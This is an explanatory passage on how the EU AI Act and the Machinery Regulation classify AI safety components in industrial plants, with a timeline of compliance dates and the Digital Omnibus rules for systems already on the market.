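Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure may endanger people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or performance optimisation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

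A language model that saves energy when heating a tank of harmless warm water would probably fall outside the definition. A model that sets a reactor's temperature is harder to classify. Its purpose may be purely economic, but a wrong setpoint could contribute to a runaway reaction. The supplier could argue that the safety instrumented system would stop the reaction, so the model's failure alone endangers nobody. The definition doesn't specify whether to judge the danger with or without such protection.

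An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or its use is specifically listed, as it is for safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that supervises a chemical reactor might meet neither condition unless it is part of a regulated product such as pressure equipment.

The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
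|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for European Commission guidelines on high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | These duties begin for AI in regulated products, and equivalent rules for machinery must apply |

For machinery, the Commission now has to write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in the meantime. Manufacturers can also use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

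The European Parliament maintains in its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), that this change keeps an equivalent level of protection. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, raises concern about removing machinery from the AI Act's direct regime, because AI increasingly performs functions that protect workers. Neither view can be tested until the Commission has written the new machinery rules, and EUROGIP expects the effect of those rules to depend on their exact content.

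Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The provider must then comply in full. The provision has no rule on whether replacing one language model with another counts as a significant change. There is a strong case that it does, because two models can behave very differently on the same plant.
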